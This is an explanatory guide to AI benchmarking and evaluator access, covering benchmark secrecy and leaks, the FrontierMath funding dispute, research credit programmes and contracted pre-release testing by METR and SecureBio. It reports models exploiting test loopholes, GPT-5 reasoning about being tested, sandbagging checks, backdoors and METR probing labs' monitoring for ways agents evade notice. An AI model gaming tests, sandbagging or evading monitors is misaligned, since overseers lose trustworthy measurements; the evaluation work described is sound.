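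These tests are private to different degrees. FrontierCode's 132 tasks are secret, but they are set in open-source projects, and developers can train models on that code. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent, and readers can't inspect the tasks to see whether they suit some products better than others.

Results on the index's public tests suggest why the firm made the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first on only one of the nine evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is the public test whose hidden rules it appeared to have learned. Readers can't be sure whether the model is simply good at that kind of task.

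The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying a different arrangement, in which a neutral host tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. It launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July 2026. NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit either a model or a task with an original dataset that nobody else can access. Organisations that submit data learn how leading models perform on it without running the test themselves, and those that submit models learn how they compare with others. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the institute protects the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It publishes the scores with the models' names and measures of uncertainty.

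This arrangement would suit a hospital that wants to test models on records it could never publish. But both sides have to trust the host, and because taking part is voluntary, a developer can skip any test it expects to do badly on. NIST promises that the test data won't be in any model's training set, but it can't know this unless the owner has never shared the data with anyone else.

AITE is also still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. In its announcement, NIST described the first tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks but will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase. It warns that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

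### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that would stay unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by a project contractor on the online forum LessWrong, they weren't even supposed to email each other about the problems.

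On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI had reported scores below 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Those details became public in January 2025, after the contractor complained that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

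Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for this before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before o3 came out.

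Epoch AI has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians about the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, wrote on LessWrong that the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing who was paying. Epoch AI later said it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both can be true if the contract only prevented it from naming the company. Many contributors didn't know who the sponsor was, and Besiroglu apologised.

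Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Several people objected that OpenAI could keep that promise and still test one experimental model after another on the problems, adopting whatever changes raised the score. There is no evidence that it did, but no rival had the same opportunity.

The holdout set was supposed to settle whether o3's score was genuine. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the institute was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but, as The Decoder reported, said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Under the final plan, OpenAI would receive the statements of 50 holdout problems without the solutions. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled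 and argued for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His argument for unseen problems is fair, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has since been more open. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, for example, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. But in 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still listed OpenAI as having exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

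Epoch AI's biggest change was a new benchmark of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It began with 14 questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The prompts are public, and a program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI charges for access to these programs but commits to offering everyone the same terms. There is no answer key to leak, and Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it. The method works only when a program can recognise a correct answer that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't produce a score for comparing models.

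Secrecy also made FrontierMath's mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the original 350 problems had been public, so outsiders could not have found most of the errors. Publishing more problems might not have led to quick corrections, however. One of the public problems had a misprint that Epoch AI corrected only in January 2026, about eleven months after the date on that public set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed.

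### Choosing how much to publish

The best argument for publishing test items is that people who didn't write them can check them. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Outsiders can't check whether the benchmark's private tasks are just as faulty.

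AI tools have weakened this argument a little. Epoch AI's big correction began with an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. OpenAI's audit also relied on agents to examine suspicious tasks. An author with a secret dataset can now do much of the checking without a crowd of volunteers, but still has to choose to do it and publish the results.

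For a benchmark that ranks the leading models, the case for keeping most items private is now stronger. Wrong answer keys usually lower everyone's score, while contamination raises the scores of careless or dishonest developers. The results for ERNIE and Kimi suggest that contamination is raising the scores of current models. Publishing items is better when the aim is to report a failure, help developers fix it or let people with little money run the test, since a small leak does less harm in those cases.

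The pharmacists want both a fair comparison and a test that everyone can use, so splitting their questions into public and private sets makes sense, though 200 private questions is on the low side. The 50 questions with quoted passages and the 30 about photographs are all public and may differ in difficulty from the rest. The pharmacists should therefore leave them out of the leak test, divide the other 520 original questions at random into 320 public and 200 private, and compare scores on those two sets. If a model scored 80% on the public set and 72% on the private one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.6 points, so they could only just detect the 8-point gap.

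The group should put a canary in the public files and keep a dated list of everyone who has seen the private questions, including any funder. It should tell contributors about any such access before they write questions. Two pharmacists from outside the group could check the private answer key blind, under a confidentiality agreement, and the group could publish the rate of disagreement. These steps would give readers some reason to trust a score on questions they can't see.

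## Getting early access to a model as a contributor

The pharmacists now have 600 questions and need models to try them on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and anyone in a supported country can pay to use most of the leading closed ones. The pharmacists only need to apply if they want free credits or a model that its developer hasn't opened to everyone, so the first step is to work out whether they need either.

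### Open weights and paid access

A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't need the developer's approval. The developer never sees the questions and can't cut the test short. The model also stays the same, so another team can repeat the test years later. For a contributor with no budget, a small open model is a good way to find ambiguous questions and broken scorers.

Contributors can use open models without permission, but the largest ones need several expensive processors. The Center for AI Safety offers free time on 80 A100 graphics processors to researchers working on the safety of machine learning, according to its *Compute Cluster* page, but they have to apply. A score on an open model is also weak evidence of how a particular closed model would do.

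Closed models are usually just as easy to access for anyone who can pay. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* tells applicants that they can open an account and use Claude models immediately, without contacting the company first.

Short questions are cheap to run. At its launch in 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 answer tokens, according to OpenAI. If each of the pharmacists' questions took 500 tokens and each answer 200, a full run would have cost about $16. With 5,000 tokens per answer, as a reasoning model might use, it would have cost about $190. Tests of agents are much more expensive. With a limit of $2 per task, running one model on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks could cost up to $1,462.

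### Research credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give researchers credit to spend on their public models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is at least as old as GPT-4. OpenAI reopened it in February 2025 after some changes and was still taking applications in August 2026. It awards up to $1,000 in credit, which expires after a year.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* restricts the program's credits to people at academic or research organisations and nonprofits that do research. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who just misses the December review might not receive credits until late April or May, when the model they wanted to test may no longer be the newest.

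Anthropic also awards $1,000 but reviews applications every month. It supports only AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to applicants it turns down.

The Gemini Academic Program offers credits and higher rate limits. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks first among the research areas that particularly interest the company. Only academics can apply, and Google can withdraw the credits at its discretion. The page's sample code calls Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Google probably still maintains the programme.

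Google's programme would suit the pharmacists best, provided one of them has an academic post. But waiting even a month for help with a $190 bill makes little sense unless they have no budget. Credits are more useful for agent tests, though $1,000 wouldn't cover the SWE-Bench Pro run above.

A newer OpenAI programme is easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promises free access to its frontier models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes model access, training and support for scientific work, and mentions the Researcher Access Program separately as the source of API credits. A benchmark author could probably use the free access to check draft questions, but would still need the API to run a thousand of them from a script.

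### GPT-4 in return for an eval

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested it for the company. Contributors were offered early access to the model after it had launched. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use GPT-4 from the first day, within a usage cap, and developers could join a waiting list for API access.

In its launch post on its developer forum, *GPT-4 is here! OpenAI's newest language model*, OpenAI promised "priority API access to those who contribute evals". In the waiting list's confirmation email, which a user copied into *How long is GPT4 wait list*, OpenAI specified that it would give priority to developers who had already built something with its API, and that people could also gain priority by contributing evals that it merged.

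On the project's page, OpenAI offered GPT-4 access "for a limited time" to people who contributed high-quality evals. It gave access only to the email address on the pull request, and said it had too many submissions to make exceptions. Contributors who used different addresses for GitHub and OpenAI therefore had to notice the email rule before submitting.

The terms on the submission form that hbVLMedia filled in were more limited than those on the project page. Access was for "a limited number of contributors", and applicants had to acknowledge that they might not get it even if their eval met every requirement. The offer didn't mention free credits, so contributors given early access to GPT-4 would apparently still have to pay to use it.

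Most contributors couldn't run their evals on GPT-4 before submitting them, but those who paid for ChatGPT Plus could have typed fifteen questions into the chat window. This would have been only a rough check, since the chat version may have had different instructions and settings, but it could have kept people from submitting evals that were far too easy.

For a while, submitting an eval could also get contributors access to gpt-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 50 pages of text at once and cost twice as much. In the forum thread *Gpt-4-32k => The model*, someone apparently from OpenAI wrote that this version had no waiting list and that submitting an eval was the only way to get it.

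The main reward, early access to GPT-4, lost most of its value on 6 July 2023, when OpenAI opened the standard version to every API customer with a record of successful payments. *GPT-4 API general availability* reported that millions of developers had requested access since March and that OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of July. OpenAI merged hbVLMedia's eval on 7 June and expected to enable access within a few days, so the reward put hbVLMedia less than a month ahead of other paying customers. A contributor whose eval OpenAI accepted in March would have gained more than three months.

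OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an end date for the offer or the number of people who got access through it. Counting merged evals wouldn't give that number, because OpenAI never promised access for every merged eval and some people may have contributed several. On a later version of the project page, OpenAI still invites evals but no longer mentions GPT-4 access.

### Open calls for testers

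Around September 2023, outsiders could also apply to join OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts who try to make models misbehave. Applications closed on 1 December that year. OpenAI chose members for each project and told them not to expect to test every new model.

OpenAI's call of 20 December 2024, *Early access for safety testing*, was closer to what most independent evaluators want. It invited safety researchers to try the company's next frontier models before release. They could build new evals or create controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models couldn't yet cause. OpenAI stressed that early access would not replace its formal safety testing. The call was open for three weeks, over the holidays, and closed on 10 January 2025.

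Applicants had to describe their research focus and experience, link to their papers and code, and choose between two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*. OpenAI warned on the form that o3 wouldn't be available for several weeks. It was now selecting people based on their record and plans, whereas in 2023 an unknown user could earn access with one good eval.

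OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed researchers to use the models only for safety research. OpenAI could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms and could end access without notice. Researchers didn't have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any they gave without restriction. The terms don't mention publication, although OpenAI's general business terms also applied.

By late 2026, OpenAI was taking applications mainly for restricted models and fellowships. On 30 October it released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organisations. OpenAI limits its use to "internal research by authorized users", so a biologist who wants to publish benchmark scores should ask whether the terms allow it. OpenAI (2026) also invited outside researchers to apply for a safety fellowship with evaluation among its priorities, but the fellowship began in September. For unreleased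 models, the company has chosen a few organisations itself. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot with four of them. Anthropic also reserves unreleased models for a very limited number of testing partners.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can apply | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 for public models | Academics, research organisations, nonprofits | Running, with quarterly reviews |
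| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 for public models | Safety and alignment researchers | Apparently running, with monthly reviews |
| Gemini Academic Program | Credits and higher rate limits | Academics | Apparently running, with monthly reviews |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | A restricted biology model | Research organisations | Running |
| OpenAI Evals offer | Earlier API access to GPT-4 | Anyone | Ended |
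| OpenAI's December 2024 call | o3-mini and o3 before release | Safety researchers | Closed |

There doesn't seem to be an open call now for testers of unreleased general-purpose models, so independent contributors should plan to test them on release day.

### Is access a good payment for test items?

The backlog of 462 pull requests suggests that the 2023 offer attracted people. The offer was also unusually fair in one respect, because contributors didn't need a university post or publications. Everyone could use the evals they wrote for free.

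Many contributors may have cared more about getting access than about the evals they wrote. On 25 March 2023, a developer named fehzan, who wanted GPT-4 for some live projects, asked on OpenAI's forum whether there was anything to do besides wait. Someone replied that they had heard the company was looking for help with evals. Wanting access is a legitimate reason to write an eval, but it encourages people to write the quickest one a reviewer will accept rather than a careful one. OpenAI evidently expected this, since it warned that it would ignore spam and low-quality submissions.

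The offer also rewarded only evals that exposed faults, so a contributor who wrote an excellent test that GPT-4 passed would probably get nothing. That makes sense for a company looking for faults to fix, but less for anyone comparing models. OpenAI decided which evals to accept, and it could have rejected embarrassing ones without anyone noticing. There is no sign that it did, and a contributor could always publish a rejected eval elsewhere.

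The most serious drawback for contributors was that their evals were no longer a reliable test of later models by the time they could run them on GPT-4. They had to submit the questions before receiving access, and OpenAI had reserved the right to use them to improve its services. The questions were also already public by then.

A contributor facing a similar offer could submit a random half of the questions and keep the rest private to test for leaks. With only 100 questions in each half, though, a model's scores on the two halves would have to differ by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

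Early access is a reasonable reward for bug reports but a poor one for independent testing. The 2024 terms were better for evaluators because they could use the model without handing over a dataset or a report. The best arrangement would probably combine those terms with the openness of 2023, and reward sound tests whether or not the model passes them.

### What to ask for, and what to do after a refusal

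A good application is specific about what the test measures, how many calls it needs and what they will cost. Running a pilot on an open-weight model is the easiest way to get those figures, and it also gives the applicant working code to link to.

The applicant should ask for the exact version of the model and how long it will stay available. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, the name `gpt-4` pointed to whichever version the company currently recommended. Testers could fix the version by calling `gpt-4-0314`, but OpenAI initially planned to support it only until 14 June. On that schedule, hbVLMedia would have had it for a few days. The model name in the API's response is more reliable than the model's own answer about what it is. On launch day, a new subscriber selected GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and it answered that it was GPT-3 and that GPT-4 did not exist.

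Rate limits can also slow a test. GPT-4's default limit was 40,000 tokens a minute, so the pharmacists' longer run would have taken at least 80 minutes, and a large agent test could have taken days. An applicant with private test questions should also ask whether the company will store the prompts or train on them.

It's best to agree on publication terms in writing before the first run, including whether the developer can see the results early or remove anything. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before its outside safety assessors publish, and it may request redactions. An independent applicant could reasonably accept a short, fixed delay before publishing a dangerous flaw, but shouldn't give the company a veto over an ordinary benchmark score.

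Research credits don't include permission to test safeguards, so anyone doing that needs to get it separately. Anthropic applies its usual enforcement rules to people in its programme. It may exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, and it directs others to its bug bounty, which pays for finding ways around its safeguards. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policies, and those who think it has suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

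Applicants may learn very little from a refusal about the quality of their proposal. Anthropic may refuse by not replying after the first Monday of the month. Applicants can try again later and pay for a smaller run in the meantime. Running a random 100 of the pharmacists' questions would cost about $32 at GPT-4's launch prices, even with long answers, and would give a score accurate to within about 10 points. Borrowing someone else's early access is a bad idea, since OpenAI's 2024 terms forbade sharing it and both people could have lost out.

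A contributor who is refused access to an unreleased model can prepare the eval and run it once the model is public. The result will come too late to influence the release, but it will describe the version people actually use. If the model stays restricted, the contributor could offer the eval to a group that already has access, and agree beforehand that the group will publish the score whatever it is.

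## Testing a model before release under contract

Most groups that test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities have a contract with the developer, which chose them. Many other people use the model early for different reasons, such as the nearly 200 early-access partners who, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), gave feedback on how GPT-5.5 handled real work. Evaluators under contract need things those partners don't, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

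In 2024, critics complained that AI companies hardly used external evaluators. The list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is consistent with this. METR published its first evaluation in partnership with developers in March 2023, on GPT-4 and Claude, and its next in August 2024, on GPT-4o, almost three months after that model's launch. It has since published ten more, most recently on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. External evaluators now get access to models more often, but what they can do with a model varies, and they rarely have it for long.

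### What OpenAI provides

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Organisations can run their own tests on a model, review OpenAI's methods, or supply experts who try the model on problems from their field and rate its help in a survey.

OpenAI used a methods review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can train such a model further, so OpenAI did this itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked reviewers to check its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the process in response and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test this way, but they must largely trust the company's results.

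Organisations that run their own tests get early checkpoints of the model and some of OpenAI's internal results. Those working on biology or hacking test the model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do, and tests with them show what an ordinary user could get out of it. A good result with safeguards alone can be misleading, because somebody may later find a way around them.

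Some evaluators can also read the model's full reasoning, which helps them spot sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly named the METR task it was working on.

OpenAI also offers zero data retention "where needed", meaning that it doesn't store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This helps evaluators keep held-out test sets private, but it may not be available with every kind of access. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, its access to visible reasoning came without zero data retention. METR examined the reasoning in only 81 runs, though it didn't link that number to the retention terms. Under the same terms, an evaluator with secret tasks would have to choose between protecting them and reading the model's reasoning.

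OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline, including METR, which accepts only access and free use of the models for these evaluations. These rules remove the most direct incentive to please the developer, but assessors still have some reason to do so, because the developer decides whom to invite next time and, in OpenAI's case, also approves what they publish about an unreleased model.

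### Three dimensions of access

An evaluator's access to a model can mean a week of using it through a chat window or a month of examining its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

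With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read what comes back. This access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints, raw reasoning, a "helpful-only" version that hasn't learned to refuse, and the ability to switch off the filters around the model. The main weakness is that evaluators see only the behaviour their prompts produce. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a tester who makes 300 runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

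Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking a certain answer to a multiple-choice question. A black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, while a grey-box tester can read the 30% directly after one call. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, which can bring out an ability that the model has learned to hide or refuse to use.

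White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output. This gives them a better chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, than black-box testers, who would have to guess the trigger.

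The information dimension covers the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, its own test results and its safeguards. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, for example, evaluators need its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to judge whether it lacks the knowledge or is following orders. Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three Access Levels:

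| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What evaluators can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reasoning and versions without safeguards | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Rare behaviour, backdoors, abilities that need fine-tuning to appear |
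| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and model settings | At least 20 business days | Abilities hidden by refusals or poor prompting | Behaviour that shows only in the model's internals |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More of the hidden behaviour, including sandbagging | Dangers for which nobody has designed a test |

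Deeper access to the model, more time with it, and better documentation can partly make up for one another. For example, access to word probabilities saves time because evaluators need fewer runs. But a long internal report is of little use to evaluators who have the model for only four days. Even complete documentation won't make a backdoor easy to find by prompting, so a developer can't simply offer documentation in place of deeper access.

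The evidence for AL3 is weaker than the evidence for the other levels. Researchers have shown the value of white-box methods on open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Companies had already offered many of its parts separately, including fine-tuning and word probabilities.

### How long evaluators get

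miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so those rows are less certain than the others. The figure for GPT-5.5 is from SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
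| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio |

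All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days in AL1, the lowest level. Three weeks is 15 business days. SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, included only six weekdays and fell over Easter. Many evaluators' periods never become public, so those in the table may not be typical.

The usable time can also be shorter than the official period. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second one was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. It collected nearly all the results in the report after the warning, so it had about a week for those measurements, including only two days before it sent the draft.

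With so little time, evaluators mostly rely on tests they already have. They can debug these on a public model beforehand, but they can't prepare for behaviour they haven't seen. According to miclchen, Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Giving none was probably more useful to readers than a confident report based on a few hurried tests.

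### Three tests of OpenAI models

METR's main measure of a model's ability to work alone is its 50% time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form of this curve, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The estimate is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks longer than *h*.

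For GPT-5, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. It also used an AI monitor to search the reasoning from 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead its developers about its abilities, or survive on its own as a rogue system.

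The conclusion also depended on OpenAI's written answers to METR's questions. OpenAI said, for example, that it hadn't directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But METR noted that it hadn't verified similar answers OpenAI gave about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such answers are weaker evidence than a test, though a company takes a real risk if it gives a false one under its own name.

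SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 shows how much results depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model itself was still trained to refuse some requests. It refused none of SecureBio's virology questions and beat every human expert who had taken the test. On most of the nine protein design tasks, which required using software tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. A helpful-only version would probably have avoided this. With the filter off, SecureBio also couldn't tell how often the released product would refuse harmful requests, so it needed the protected version as well.

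In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had given it unusually good access. METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot on risk reporting. The model exploited weaknesses in the tests so often that its score depended mainly on how METR counted those runs:

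| Treatment of the runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, far longer than any task in the test. The interval was so wide because leaving out the suspect runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of how to count such runs had mattered much less seven months earlier, when counting them as successes instead of failures raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

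METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol still counted only as black-box under the taxonomy, but access to word probabilities or activations would probably not have fixed the estimate. METR needed longer tasks with fewer loopholes, and time to repair faulty tasks and run them again. Developers can provide the time, but evaluators have to build the tasks themselves, which gets harder with each new generation of models.

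METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but the outside test added little independent evidence about the model's ability.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents from inside the company. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators couldn't tell whether it had from a test just before release, because they would need to know how the developer trained the model and monitored it internally.

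### What the EU and the industry recommend

The European Union AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

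The Code allows two exceptions, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is already proven to be about as safe as an earlier one, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do this work.

When outsiders do take part, the Code calls for adequate access, such as access to activations, gradients, visible reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this allows exceptions, a two-week test isn't automatically a breach. All the tests in the table of periods took place before enforcement began, so they can't show whether the threat of fines has led to longer tests.

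What counts as "appropriate" is otherwise unclear. The Code allows for best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own reading, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code defines best practice partly by what developers accept among themselves. If all developers gave evaluators one week and no fine-tuning, they could argue this was accepted practice, and the Commission would have to show it wasn't good enough.

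The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, recommends giving assessors relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary". It also recommends that assessors prove they can protect confidential material before they receive any. The Forum describes its members' practices and doesn't claim to set a standard.

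The Forum believes the right access depends on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who is confirming the developer's own results may need to rerun its tests on a nearly identical model with the same prompts and scoring rules, or may only need to read the safety argument and look for gaps. An assessor who is checking whether the conclusions hold under a different method needs more time with the model. Developers also bring in outsiders to supplement their staff, such as a virologist who helps design an internal test. This help can improve the test, but it isn't an independent check.

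The Forum and the Code differ most clearly on models with fewer safeguards. The Forum says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for some assessments, while the Code gives such versions as an example of adequate access. SecureBio's trouble with refusals supports the Code's position. The Forum's minimum is also hard to apply fairly, because the developer has to decide what is necessary before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

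### Why developers limit access, and the replies

The developers' best argument against deep access is the risk of theft. Researchers have shown that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and activations and gradients expose more. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

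Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use most of these methods through a controlled interface, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. The developer can also set evaluators' accounts to expire, record everything they do, or have them work on its premises. Other industries already take such precautions with auditors. Newer techniques might let evaluators study a model without seeing its confidential details, but they aren't yet efficient enough for routine use on very large models.

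Leaks from the evaluator are another concern. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The incidents still support the Forum's demand for security checks, especially since a small nonprofit with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target.

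The release date is the better explanation for why the tests are so short. None of the above explains it, because an evaluator who can be trusted with a helpful-only model for one week can probably be trusted with it for four. But a longer test takes up staff time and may delay a product while competitors release theirs. The model may also change during the test, and the results would then apply to a version that nobody will use.

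Evaluators can reduce that last problem by building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint, then repeating the most important ones on the final model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had several checkpoints of the model, including the one OpenAI identified as the likely release version. The contract should require the developer to name the final checkpoint and report any changes or bugs immediately. It should also allow extra days if the evaluator has to start again. Under such a clause, METR could have asked for more time when OpenAI reported the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

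METR has a more basic objection to tying tests to the release date. A developer can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, long before the public sees it. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks of this kind in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. It would rather assess such risks before or during training, with enough margin to cover the next few months of progress. In 2026 its staff also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and later three weeks testing OpenAI's, for ways an AI agent could escape notice. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and neither test was tied to the launch of a particular model.

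## Running the test and reporting a comparable score

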